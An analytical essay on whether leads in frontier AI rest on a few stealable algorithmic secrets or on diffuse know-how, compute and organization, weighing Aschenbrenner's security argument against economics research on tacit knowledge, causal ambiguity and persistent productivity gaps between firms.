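# Do frontier AI leads rest on a few stealable secrets or on diffuse know-how?

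## What a lead in frontier AI is made of

Frontier AI models are the most capable models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and "the frontier" also refers to those companies. A company or country that reaches a capability before its rivals has a lead, measured by how long the rivals take to match it.

Some writers on AI think a frontier lead rests on a handful of unpublished techniques, each short enough for a spy to pick up in one conversation. Others think it rests on engineering skill, organization and computing power, which are hard to steal. A leaked technique would do little harm if the second group is right, whereas a company whose lead depends on a few techniques has to worry about what its researchers say even in casual conversation.

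Some of the quarrel comes from the word "secrets", which people use for several quite different things.

### What a rival lacks

A frontier laboratory has six kinds of asset that a rival may be short of, and they differ considerably in how they can move from one laboratory to another.

| Asset | Copied as a file? | Told in a conversation? | Hired with a person? | What the rival must still build or buy |
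|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, whole | No | No | Chips to run the model |
| Algorithmic secrets | Yes, as code or notes | Often, if short | Yes | A training run that uses them |
| Data and training environments | Yes, though large | Only the recipe for making them | Only the recipe | Whatever it could not copy |
| Code and infrastructure | The code, yes | Only in outline | In part | Machines, and the work of adapting the code to them |
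| Compute | No | No | No | All of it |
| Skill of the staff | Only what someone wrote down | Slowly and in part | Yes, for one person's share | A team that works together |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the file containing them and has chips to run it has the model, without doing their own research. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, puts the file's size at about 2 terabytes, so a thief has to move it over a network or carry it out on a disk. A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to the weights through distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's outputs. It can often collect those outputs through the ordinary paid service.

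An algorithmic secret is an unpublished technique or design choice that makes models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, uses the wider term "algorithmic insights", which includes methods for the main training run, for improving a model afterwards, and for running it cheaply. Some of these fit in a few sentences, while others run to tens of thousands of lines of code. According to the report, there is no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Its example is attention, the central mechanism of the Transformer, which is the network design behind today's language models. Participants in the report's workshop thought an idea like attention could leak through an overheard phone call. This is the judgment of a group of twenty experts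 and was not measured.

The RAND definition of "insights" covers "design know-how" as well as techniques, and includes what experts know but haven't written down. It is so broad that leads almost certainly rest on "insights" whichever side is right about what a spy could steal, so it does little to settle the dispute.

Dean goes further and sizes the secrets at 1 kilobyte of text, about a paragraph, compared with 2 terabytes for the weights. He estimates that around 1,000 employees at a leading company have broad access to its insights and could probably reproduce them from memory. He says stealing the secrets takes about a million times less bandwidth than stealing the weights, but his own figures give about two billion. More important, the kilobyte comes from how he defines a successful theft, which is taking a tenth of the most useful 10 kilobytes from the past month. That definition assumes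 that a month's progress can be ranked and condensed into a few pages of text, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

Data and training environments are harder to classify as stealable secrets or diffuse know-how. An environment is a simulated task in which a model learns by trial and error, receiving a score for its actions. The news outlet The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, according to Barber and Denain in Epoch AI's newsletter. But a rival can buy many of them. SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyzes the chip and AI industries, counts more than 35 companies selling environments and gives a price of about $20,000 for an imitation of one website. OpenAI has bought hundreds of these imitations. At that price, a few hundred would cost millions of dollars, which would hardly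 stop a serious competitor. A company is more likely to keep its choice of tasks and mix of data secret, and some of that is short enough for one person to tell another.

Code and infrastructure include the software that spreads a training run over thousands of chips and recovers when some of them fail. The code is a set of files, but its usefulness to a rival depends on how closely the rival's machines resemble the ones it was written for, and on whether the rival has someone who understands it.

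Compute is the computing power used to train, test or run models. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. A rival can't copy compute or learn it from someone, so it has to buy, house and power chips, or rent them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its budget for 2025.

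Compute and secrets are less separate than they look in the table. Epoch AI also estimates that most of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A secret is often the result of such experiments, the knowledge of which methods worked and which didn't. A rival who learns it can skip some of the experiments but not all of them, since companies that follow the frontier still run their own. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI, for example, spend much more compute on experiments than on final runs, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

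The remaining part of a lead is know-how, the skill of people and teams in making a complex process work, whether or not anyone has written it down. Tacit knowledge is the part of know-how that they have not written down or cannot fully put into words. According to a commentary from the think tank Brookings, the work involves running clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips that nobody has run before, knowing in detail how the hardware behaves, and having a deep feel for the mathematics. The commentary puts the pay of standout researchers at $5 million a year or more. A company can legally get this skill by hiring, and Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes top researchers moving steadily from one leading laboratory to another.

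When individuals leave a firm, though, its organizational capital stays behind. Economists use this term for the routines, tools, management and working relations that make a firm productive. The essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spies may also be able to pass on tacit knowledge, but that this takes more ingenuity than passing on a document.

### Putting a number on a technique

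Researchers measure the value of an algorithmic secret in compute, usually by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the technique cuts the compute needed to reach a given performance.

Suppose a laboratory needs 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that reaches a certain score on a test. It then finds a technique with a gain of 3, which cuts the compute needed to 1 × 10^25 FLOP. A rival that has only enough compute for the smaller run could not reach that score before. If it learns the technique, it can reach the score without adding the two clusters of the same size that it would otherwise have needed.

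The measure comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They take a model trained with compute C, add the technique, and estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the technique would need to perform equally well. The gain is C′/C. They studied improvements made after the main training run and took their numbers from published papers, without running experiments.

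Their results also show that the gain depends heavily on the test. They estimate that InstructGPT, an early method of training a model to follow instructions using human ratings, gave a gain of more than 3,900x at following instructions but none on many other language tasks. A claim that a secret gives a 3x gain is therefore incomplete unless it names the test.

It is also incomplete because the gain may depend on the size of the training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore write the gain as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C. If f is constant, a small company gets the same multiple from the technique as a large one. If f changes with C, the technique is scale-dependent, and in the cases that matter here f usually grows with C. *Rethinking LLM Advancement*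 (2025) describes the extreme case, a change that helps little at ordinary compute, or even makes the model worse, and becomes useful only when compute increases.

Stealing a technique can narrow a lead but not close it if the leader also has more compute. Suppose a leader has ten units of compute and a technique that triples its effective compute at any scale, while its rival has one unit and lacks the technique. The leader has 30 units of effective compute and the rival has 1. After a perfect theft the rival has 3, and the gap shrinks from thirtyfold to tenfold, with the remainder due to the leader's additional chips.

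### Four questions

People who argue about whether leads are stealable tend to run together four questions that call for different evidence:

1. Is the advantage concentrated in a few ideas?
2. Can a rival take those ideas?
3. Can the rival use what it has taken?
4. Do the ideas stay valuable long enough to matter?

A spy could steal a lead only if the answer to every one of these questions is yes. Evidence that laboratories leak, for example, suggests that information can be taken, but doesn't show whether anyone could do much with it.

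A secret can be valuable and easy to pass on, yet of little use to the company that receives it. In a hypothetical case, a laboratory discovers a two-sentence rule for ordering its training data. The rule has a gain of 3 in a run of 10^26 FLOP and almost none in a run of 10^24 FLOP. One of the laboratory's engineers explains the rule to a friend at a small company. The friend understands it fully, but the company gets almost nothing from it because its largest run is 10^24 FLOP.

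Suppose the same two sentences reach a company that has a large enough cluster but whose team has never trained at that size. The rule makes training unstable unless someone also adjusts a dozen other settings, which the original team does by habit and never wrote down. The company loses five months to failed runs. In the sixth month, a university group publishes the rule and the settings, making both available to everyone.

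Real secrets will vary in how long they confer an advantage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some innovations do so for only weeks and others might do so for years. They say a secret can lose its value when a better method replaces it or when somebody else discovers it independently. Independent discovery may become easier once a company has shown what is possible. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), another RAND study, starts from the observation that the cost of reproducing a capability tends to fall after its first demonstration, as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads.

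### The two views, and some positions between them

The strongest case for a few secrets is that rich rivals can get chips, engineers and the published literature, but can't buy what the leaders have stopped publishing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the gain from better algorithms at about threefold a year, so if a laboratory kept two years of such progress to itself, a rival would need nine times the compute to get the same result. If most of that progress comes from a few ideas, and each can be explained in a conversation, then one well-placed informant could help a rival as much as a very large data center would.

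Those who think a lead rests on know-how reply that the idea is the easy part. A frontier training run involves many choices about data, hardware and testing, and a team learns to make them well from its earlier mistakes. A thief who gets the idea doesn't have to discover it, but must still make it work on different machines with different people. Proponents of this view can also point out that researchers often move between laboratories. If researchers could easily take what matters with them, the differences between laboratories should have disappeared by now. Those who think a lead rests on secrets might answer that these differences have largely disappeared among the American companies.

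Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take one of several intermediate positions. They argue that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to an actor with the compute, data and engineers to use it, though an actor without them might sell it to one that has them. On this view, the same leak could be disastrous or harmless depending on which country it reaches.

Epoch AI considers compute the most important part of a lead. In its essay, it doubts that companies with a tenth of the frontier's compute can make up the difference by copying ideas, partly because the leaders also copy from them. A technique that helps both sides equally leaves the gap unchanged. Distillation helps the follower more, and Epoch AI offers a self-described weak guess that it shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several without closing it.

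Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed AI progress between 2012 and 2023, and their results partly support both views. A couple of changes account for most of the gains, as people who think leads rest on a few secrets would expect. But those gains grow with compute, so they favored whoever had the most of it. Both changes were also published, so the finding describes how progress is distributed among ideas and can't settle how much of today's lead is secret.

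The secrets may also be worth little. *How useful is the information you get*, a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, doubts that AI companies have much "secret sauce", mainly because open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind closed ones despite less compute and worse data. This weakens the case that the lead rests on a few hidden techniques, but also the case that it rests on know-how outsiders cannot get, since the developers of open models evidently have a good deal of that know-how already.

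## The argument that a few secrets carry the lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made probably the best-known case that a spy could steal a frontier lead. In Situational Awareness, a book-length essay he published online in June 2024, he argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system that could do all the work of an AI researcher, could plausibly arrive by 2027. In the chapter "Lock Down the Labs", he warns that American laboratories are about to lose the methods for building AGI to the Chinese government because they guard them no better than a startup guards its software. He thinks stealing those methods would be worth as much to China as a computing cluster at least ten times larger.

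Put in order, his reasoning goes like this:

1. Better algorithms contribute about as much to AI progress as more compute does.
2. They cut the compute needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude a year, which is a factor of roughly three.
3. The leading laboratories have stopped publishing them, so a laboratory that keeps its secrets will pull ahead.
4. Training ever larger models on internet text will soon stop working, because the text is running out.
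5. A few breakthroughs will get past this shortage, and a country without them will be stuck.
6. Someone who knows a breakthrough can pass it on in a short conversation.

He concludes that leaked secrets are probably the likeliest way for China to stay competitive.

### Algorithms, compute and the shortage of data

Most of Aschenbrenner's numbers are in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of *Situational Awareness*. The longest record is for ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2021, researchers cut the compute needed for a given score by about 100-fold every four years. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models up to 2023, with a wider margin of error. Aschenbrenner extends this trend to the secrets that laboratories are keeping now. But both records come largely from years when researchers published their best methods, so they measure how fast the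 whole field progressed, not how much of that progress one company could have kept to itself.

His claim that algorithms matter about as much as compute fits the long-run trends, in which each grows about threefold a year. It fits less well with his figures for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023). Training compute grew 3,000- to 10,000-fold between them, and efficiency only 10- to 100-fold. He makes up the difference with what he calls "unhobbling", improvements such as getting a model to reason in steps or to use tools. He admits that these are hard to put on the same scale, as Davidson and colleagues' widely varying estimates for InstructGPT show.

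He points out that training data is running short. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the main public scrape of the web holds about 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates. Repeating the same text helps for a while, but the benefit falls to almost nothing after about 16 passes. He expects the solution to resemble the training of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which first imitated human experts and then became better than any human by playing millions of games against itself. Language models would need their own version of that second stage.

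Normally a rival can make up for a missing technique with more chips. If scaling has stopped working, no number of chips will make up for a missing breakthrough, so secrets matter more. Aschenbrenner writes in "Lock Down the Labs" that even far more compute won't produce a better model, but he sounds less sure in the opening chapter. There he says only that improvement could become much tougher, and he sees a "very real chance" that nobody solves the problem and progress stalls.

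Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that Aschenbrenner had shown only that researchers were hopeful. Unlike a game of Go, most tasks people give a language model don't end in a win or loss that it can learn from. If nobody found a breakthrough, there would be nothing to steal. Aschenbrenner turned out to be closer to the truth on this point. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blogger's scorecard of the essay's forecasts, credits him with anticipating models that use more computing on a problem before they answer. OpenAI released o1, its first such model, within months of the essay.

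### How long the lead has to be

If efficiency grows by half an order of magnitude a year, a lead of L years is worth a factor of 10^(0.5 × L) in compute. Aschenbrenner expects unhobbling to add gains of roughly similar size, so the right-hand column of this table doubles the rate to one order of magnitude a year.

| Lead | Worth in compute at his basic rate | Worth at double the rate |
|---|---|---|
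| 4 months | 1.5x | 2.2x |
| 6 months | 1.8x | 3.2x |
| 1 year | 3.2x | 10x |
| 2 years | 10x | 100x |
| 4 years | 100x | 10,000x |

Aschenbrenner says the secrets could easily be worth 10x to 100x. At his basic rate, that requires a lead of two to four years. With a lead of four months, they are worth about 1.5x, and a rival could make up the difference by buying 50% more chips. Their value therefore depends almost entirely on the length of the lead, and he offers little evidence for how long it will be. He expects American laboratories to be "years ahead" by default. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview from the same month, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubted that the lead would be as long as two years. Aschenbrenner replied that it would be that long if the laboratories locked down, because America has much better scientists.

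He also says the secrets matter more than American export controls on chips, which he guesses raise the cost of compute for Chinese laboratories about threefold. At his basic rate, a factor of three equals a lead of just under a year, so his comparison holds only if the lead from the secrets is longer.

He told Patel that even six months would make a huge difference, but he was assuming a much faster rate of progress than the historical one, because he expects AI systems to take over AI research and make many years of progress in one. At the historical rate, six months is worth less than a doubling of compute.

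A short lead in practice wouldn't refute him, however, because he is describing the lead that laboratories would have if they kept their secrets, and he thinks they are leaking badly. A four-month gap could be what remains of a two-year gap after the leaks, or it could mean that rivals need only four months to work things out for themselves. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how the rivals caught up.

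In the same chapter he quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumes that China has fully penetrated American labs and downloads their research and code every night. Andreessen gives no evidence, and his assumption would weaken the argument that secrets carry the lead. If China already had all the secrets, any remaining lead would have to come from something else, such as chips, people or organization.

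Kannegieter cites a remark by Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, as evidence that the company was not hiding breakthroughs. She said in 2024 that the models inside OpenAI "are not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free. Her remark makes years of hidden progress only somewhat less likely, because she was comparing models and not promising methods that researchers had tried only in small experiments.

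### What could leak, and from whom

According to Aschenbrenner, thousands of people whose backgrounds the laboratories hardly check have access to the most important secrets, and some of these people gossip at parties in San Francisco. He still thinks companies can defend the secrets, because probably only "dozens" of people at a given laboratory need the implementation details of a given breakthrough, even if more need the general idea, and a company could vet and monitor that smaller group closely.

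These two claims are in tension. People at a party mostly let slip the general idea. If that is enough to give away the lead, vetting a few dozen people won't protect it, because many others know the idea too. If a rival also needs the details, vetting could work, but party gossip is much less dangerous than he claims.

By his own account, then, the more serious danger is that a rival gets hold of someone who knows the details and can explain them at length. He imagines a Chinese laboratory offering such a person $100 million. He also heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had emailed nearly everyone named on Google's paper about its Gemini model and offered them senior jobs. If so, the emails fit either view of where a lead comes from, because ByteDance may have wanted what these people knew or their ability to do the work.

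Patel asked Aschenbrenner why China would find the breakthrough hard to work out if it fits on the back of a napkin. He also asked whether China wouldn't have to hire the researcher if the breakthrough depends on a gifted researcher's intuition. Aschenbrenner answered that there are several layers. The fundamental approach is quick to communicate, but getting it to work takes a lot of details. Below that is the large-scale engineering that makes a big training run succeed. He accepted that this engineering is closer to tacit knowledge, but he expected China to "figure that out". When Patel asked why China could figure out the engineering and not the breakthrough, Aschenbrenner said "I don't know" and turned to a mistake that German physicists made in their wartime atomic project.

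He needs to answer that question because his argument works only if ideas are hard to find and engineering is easy to learn. He could argue that engineering rewards persistence, since a failed training run usually gives the team something to fix, while a team that lacks an idea may not know what it is missing. People who think leads rest on know-how believe nearly the opposite.

In *The Leopold Model*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees with much of the essay but names poor security at the laboratories as his biggest point of agreement with it. He thinks the complaint about security holds with or without the rest of the argument. That complaint, however, bears only on whether a rival could take the secrets.

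### The comparison with trading firms

Aschenbrenner compares AI labs with quantitative trading firms such as Jane Street, which look for statistical patterns in prices. Several people told him they could tell a competitor enough in an hour to reduce their firm's edge to about zero. Yet these firms often keep their edge for years or decades. He takes this as a sign that private companies can protect secrets that are both short and valuable.

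A trading edge is an unusual kind of secret, though, because it stops working when too many people use it. Suppose a firm notices that a certain share tends to rise on Friday afternoons, so it buys on Friday mornings. If other firms do the same, they push up the morning price until the profit is gone. A training technique keeps working for everyone who has it. If it cuts a laboratory's compute needs by a factor of three, it still does so after ten rivals have learned it. The laboratory loses ground to those rivals, but its own models are no worse.

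The comparison still holds despite this, since Aschenbrenner is writing about a race between countries, where relative position is what counts. But it exaggerates the damage from a leak. The trading firm loses its whole edge in an hour, while the laboratory loses one technique's contribution to its lead and keeps whatever comes from its chips, data and staff. Having less to lose from any single leak may also help explain why laboratories have been more careless than trading firms.

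The harm from a leak also depends on who receives it. A rival trading firm already has the capital, computer systems and traders to use what it hears. The comparison therefore gives reason to worry about a leak to another well-equipped laboratory, but much less reason to worry about a leak to a country without one.

Trading firms may keep their edges for a long time because they are good at keeping secrets, as Aschenbrenner thinks, or because an hour's talk gives away less than his informants believe. The edge may also depend on fast systems, clean data and people who notice when a pattern has stopped working. Aschenbrenner gives no example of a firm that lost its edge through such a talk, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter.

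### What a thief would still need

Aschenbrenner concedes in Situational Awareness that stealing GPT-4 "without the underlying recipe" wouldn't do much for China. A model soon falls behind, whereas a laboratory can use a good method in every later training run. He expects stolen weights to become far more dangerous once a model can do AI research. He probably underestimates what GPT-4 was worth to a thief, who could have run it as a product or used it for distillation. But he is surely right that having a model is different from being able to make the next one.

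The argument largely assumes, among other things, that a thief could follow a stolen recipe. Patel pointed out that export controls leave China with somewhat different chips, so its engineers would have to make different trade-offs and probably rewrite code. Aschenbrenner may well be right that they would manage, but it would take them time, and by his own arithmetic the value of the secrets is the time they save. Suppose a thief takes everything from a leader two years ahead and needs a year to get it working. The thief is then one year behind instead of two, which reduces its disadvantage from 10x to about 3x. If the lead were only four months, a thief that needed a year would do better to keep working on its own methods.

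A thief also needs compute to use stolen secrets. Aschenbrenner thinks China may be able to build power plants and data centers faster than the United States. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a later chapter of Situational Awareness, he sees "a clear path to being competitive" for China unless American laboratories become much more secure. If China gets at least as many chips as its rivals, secrets could be the main thing it lacks, and protecting them would matter as much as he says. If chips stay scarce there, a stolen technique would help China less, because it would multiply a much smaller supply of compute.

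Finally, the thief must be unable to find the idea alone in about the same time. Patel raised the history of parallel invention, in which several people invent something like the light bulb at once because earlier work has made it the obvious next step. Aschenbrenner's own description strengthens this objection. He says that everyone was already working on self-play and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and that the solution would probably look "somewhat obvious in retrospect". A short, obvious idea is easy to steal, but other people are also more likely to think of it.

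His best reply is that a short answer can take a long time to find. He notes that getting the details of a simple idea right usually takes many failed projects in this field. If a laboratory tries fifty versions of a method, each in an expensive experiment, and one works, it can describe that version in two sentences, and anyone who hears them can skip the other forty-nine experiments. Such a secret is worth stealing even if every rival is looking in the same place, but only until one of them finds or publishes it.

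The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, a few months after OpenAI's o1. Dubach takes this as evidence that algorithms spread through papers and reverse engineering, and contrasts them with nuclear weapons, which states could control by controlling uranium and plutonium. R1's release alone doesn't rule out a leak, but DeepSeek also published an account of how it trained the model, so others could then learn the basic method without stealing it.

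## Why know-how resists copying, and how long gaps between firms last

Research on ordinary companies gives some reason to doubt Aschenbrenner's expectation that a rival with the right idea will work out the engineering for itself. Economists keep finding that one factory produces almost twice as much as another that makes the same product from similar inputs. Often the better methods aren't secret. General Motors ran a car plant jointly with Toyota for about 25 years and could watch everything Toyota did there, but it was still slow to adopt the same methods in its other plants.

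A rival might likewise know what a leading AI laboratory does and still be unable to do it. But whether the comparison with car plants holds depends on what makes good methods hard to copy.

### Skills that people cannot explain

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. His *Tacit Knowing* (1962) starts from the fact that people can ride a bicycle without being able to explain how they keep their balance. Polanyi's explanation is that a cyclist attends to the ride while relying on many small muscular movements. She can't study those movements while relying on them, and she rides worse if she tries, so she is least able to describe the movements she relies on most.

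He thinks the same is true of recognizing things. Medical students learn a disease's symptoms from a textbook, but the list is useless to them until they have practiced at the bedside. An engineer who glances at a training run's charts and suspects a problem may have this kind of skill.

Polanyi argues that people can teach skills they can't fully put into words, but only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to follow the instructions and, in doing so, discovers something the teacher was unable to say.

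Tacit knowledge can be short and simple. *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (Nelson and Winter, 1982) repeats Polanyi's example of swimmers, who stay afloat largely by keeping more air in their lungs than usual. Most of them don't know they do this. Someone who had noticed it could tell a spy in one sentence, but that wouldn't make the spy able to swim.

Nelson and Winter also treat tacitness as a matter of degree. Algebra is easier to teach in words than carpentry, and carpentry is easier than gymnastics. How much people can put into words also depends on how hard they try. In a few emergencies, people on the ground have talked someone with no pilot's training through landing a small plane by radio. Some of what a laboratory has never written down may therefore be easy enough to write down if somebody has a strong reason to. A rival that hired one of the laboratory's researchers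 and questioned him for months would have such a reason.

### What a firm remembers

Even if every employee could explain their own job perfectly, a firm would still have knowledge that no single employee has. Nelson and Winter say this knowledge lies in routines, the regular ways people in a firm work and respond to one another. They say that organizations "remember by doing", and that blueprints are only a small part of what a firm has to remember.

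One of their examples is a crane operator who lowers the hook a little when a colleague gives a hand signal. The signal is useless unless the operator can read it. Employees also learn a local dialect, in which a phrase like "too hot" has a meaning outsiders wouldn't know. A firm that acquires all the ingredients and the recipe may therefore still produce nothing. They quote Polanyi's recollection of a new machine for blowing light bulbs that was imported into Hungary and failed for a year to make one flawless bulb, while an identical machine was working well in Germany.

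They distinguish a firm reproducing its own routine from a firm imitating another's. A company that opens a second plant can use the first as a template. When something goes wrong, its staff can check the original, and it can send experienced people to the new site. An imitator has no template, so it fills the gaps with its own solutions and ends up with a different routine. Its best tactic is to hire the people the leader would have sent to a second plant. A few may be enough, because the first experienced people on a new site save far more trouble than later ones do.

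Copying is sometimes easier than this. If a product is a new combination of standard parts, Nelson and Winter think a rival may be able to work out how to make it by taking it apart, or even from "vague rumors". They add that just knowing a problem has a solution encourages people to keep trying when they might have given up. Their theory is therefore consistent with both the breakthrough that leaks at a party and the light-bulb machine, and it doesn't show which of them a frontier training run resembles.

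### When the leader doesn't know why it is ahead

A company may also not know which of its practices make it successful, a problem economists call causal ambiguity. In *Uncertain Imitability*, Lippman and Rumelt (1982) built a model in which nobody, including the founder, can tell in advance how efficient a new firm will be. They showed that this uncertainty alone can cause lasting differences in profit, even when every firm is too small to influence prices and large firms have no cost advantage.

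Suppose a plant costs $10 million to build, and only one in five turns out to be efficient. An efficient plant earns $40 million over its life, while the others earn nothing and close. A newcomer can expect to earn $8 million on average, less than the cost of building, so it doesn't enter. The surviving plants are all very profitable because they were lucky in some combination of choices that nobody has identified, though an outsider might well suspect that they share a secret.

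If AI laboratories are like this, an employee who wants to leak the company's secret may be mistaken about what it is. He might credit a training method when the gain came mostly from how a colleague filters the data.

*Causal Ambiguity, Complexity, and Capability-Based Advantage*, a later formal study of rivals who learn by observing the leader, concludes that ambiguity is necessary but not sufficient for a capability-based lead to last. Ambiguity also matters less against a thief who can copy a whole working system, because the thief doesn't need to know which parts make it work.

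### Copying inside one company

Transfers within a company are a useful comparison for theft, because nobody has to break in and the people with the knowledge are usually there to help. Kogut and Zander (1992), in *Knowledge of the firm, combinative capabilities, and the replication of technology*, argue that firms exist largely because they move knowledge better than markets do. They separate information, such as who knows what, from know-how, such as how to organize a research team. Individuals hold this knowledge, but it also shows in how members of a group regularly cooperate. A spy can pass on the information fairly easily, but the know-how takes longer and perhaps requires several people.

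Yet firms are often bad at moving knowledge internally. Szulanski (1996) had often found comparable units of one company that differed twofold in performance, and sometimes tenfold. In *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, he studied 122 attempts by eight companies to transfer a successful practice from one unit to another. He measured the difficulty of a transfer mainly by the number of problems that staff could not handle routinely, then looked for the characteristics of the knowledge, the people and the setting that were associated with these problems.

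Managers usually blame motivation, because the unit with the knowledge won't share it or the other unit won't listen. Szulanski found three larger obstacles:

- The receiving unit lacked the background to use what it was told, which researchers call a lack of absorptive capacity.
- Nobody fully understood why the practice worked.
- The two units had a difficult working relationship.

These obstacles make know-how fairly hard to steal. A thief's strong desire for the knowledge would give him an advantage over a colleague if motivation were the main obstacle, but it doesn't help him overcome causal ambiguity, and his relationship with the source is extremely difficult. Absorptive capacity varies between thieves. A new company might have very little, while another frontier laboratory would have plenty because it has run into most of the same problems.

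Companies can speed up internal transfers of know-how by writing it down, but the documents might also help imitators. *Knowledge and the Speed of the Transfer and Imitation of Organizational Capabilities* (Zander and Kogut, 1995) tested this in manufacturing. Skills that were easy to write down and teach did move faster within a company. But the time competitors needed to imitate a new product depended instead on how widely they already knew the manufacturing methods and whether the leader kept improving the product or process. The study covered only ordinary imitation by competitors. A laboratory that documents its methods may therefore still be at risk even if it keeps improving them, because documents are much more useful to a spy who can steal them than to a competitor who never sees them.

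### How large the gaps are

Pavitt reviewed the research that built on Nelson and Winter's ideas and thought it had made the most progress where it used empirical evidence and the least where it kept to theory. Much of the relevant evidence is about productivity, which economists measure as the output a plant gets from a given amount of labor, equipment and materials.

The economist Chad Syverson reports in his survey *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) that within a narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes on average 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. The ratio is above five in China and India.

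Suppose two plants make the same office chair, and each spends $10 million a year on the same mix of labor, equipment and materials. If the plant at the 10th percentile of productivity makes 100,000 chairs, the one at the 90th makes about 192,000. To make that many without improving its methods, the less productive plant would have to spend roughly $19.2 million a year.

A laboratory that got 1.92 times as much from its compute as a rival would have a compute-equivalent gain of 1.92. That is a lead of almost seven months at the rate of progress Aschenbrenner uses, half an order of magnitude a year. Differences in skill no bigger than those among ordinary factories could therefore explain a lead of several months without any breakthrough. This is only an analogy, and it probably overstates the gap, because two leading laboratories are likely to be closer together than factories at the 90th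 and 10th percentiles of an industry. Direct estimates of how efficiently different AI developers use their compute are better evidence.

These gaps also last. According to Syverson, a plant's productivity in one year predicts its productivity in the next with a coefficient of about 0.6 to 0.8, so 60% to 80% of a plant's advantage, measured in logarithms, typically carries over each year. At those rates, a gap of 1.92x would shrink as follows.

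| Time | If 80% carries over each year | If 60% carries over each year |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.92x | 1.92x |
| 1 year | 1.68x | 1.48x |
| 3 years | 1.40x | 1.15x |
| 5 years | 1.24x | 1.05x |

The gap between plants halves in about one and a half to three years. The true figure may be longer, because measurement errors make plants look less consistent than they are. Not all of the gap comes from know-how, since some plants have newer machines or better-trained workers than the statistics record, and some charge higher prices. But if AI rivals regularly catch up within a few months, they do so much faster than factories, which means that an AI lead is either easier to copy than a factory's or based on something different.

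### Good methods that firms don't use

*Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomized trial of whether better management causes higher productivity or merely goes with it. The trial took place at large cotton-weaving firms near Mumbai. Consultants spent a month examining each plant. In 14 plants, they then spent four more months helping managers adopt 38 practices, such as recording why looms broke down, tracking defects and keeping the yarn store in order. Six comparison plants got only the initial month-long examination.

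Productivity in the 14 plants rose by 17% in the first year. These practices had been common in other countries for decades and were not secret. The owners had not heard of some of them and did not believe that others would be profitable.

The trial supports the know-how view in one respect, because these firms gained nothing from a freely available method until someone helped them install it. But it also shows that help can work quickly, since five months with competent outsiders was enough to improve the firms substantially. A laboratory that hires a group of experienced staff from a rival gets much the same kind of help.

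*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) reports that after nine years the original plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. Managers had left, and directors had been short of time. Many of the practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had demonstrably spread to other firms in the study. This is close to what Kogut and Zander would predict, though rival weavers may have doubted the methods, as the owners did at first.

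Some firms know what the better practice is and still can't adopt it. In *What Do Managers Do?* (2012), Robert Gibbons and Rebecca Henderson consider several reasons why firms stay behind. Managers may not realize they are behind, may not know what to do about it, or may have no incentive to act. They may also know what to do and try hard to do it, but fail to change the organization. Gibbons and Henderson focus on this last case, which they explain with relational contracts, informal understandings that no court could enforce.

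Any worker on Toyota's assembly lines can pull a cord to call for help with a problem, and the line stops if nobody solves it in time. Workers will use the cord only if they believe that managers won't punish them for lost production, and managers will tolerate it only if they believe that workers won't abuse it. Another company can install the cord in a day but may need years to build that trust. An AI laboratory has a similar problem if its researchers hide failed experiments for fear of losing some of their compute.

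### Two attempts to copy a whole factory

In 1982, General Motors closed a plant in Fremont, California, that had a poor record for quality and absenteeism. It reopened the plant with Toyota in 1984 as New United Motor Manufacturing, or NUMMI. Toyota ran production, and most of the workers had been at the plant under GM.

*The Machine That Changed the World* (Womack, Jones and Roos, 1990) compared the hours of labor that plants needed to assemble a car. A GM plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, needed 31 hours, Toyota's Takaoka plant in Japan needed 16, and NUMMI needed 19. Within about three years, NUMMI's largely American workforce had got most of the way from GM's performance to Toyota's.

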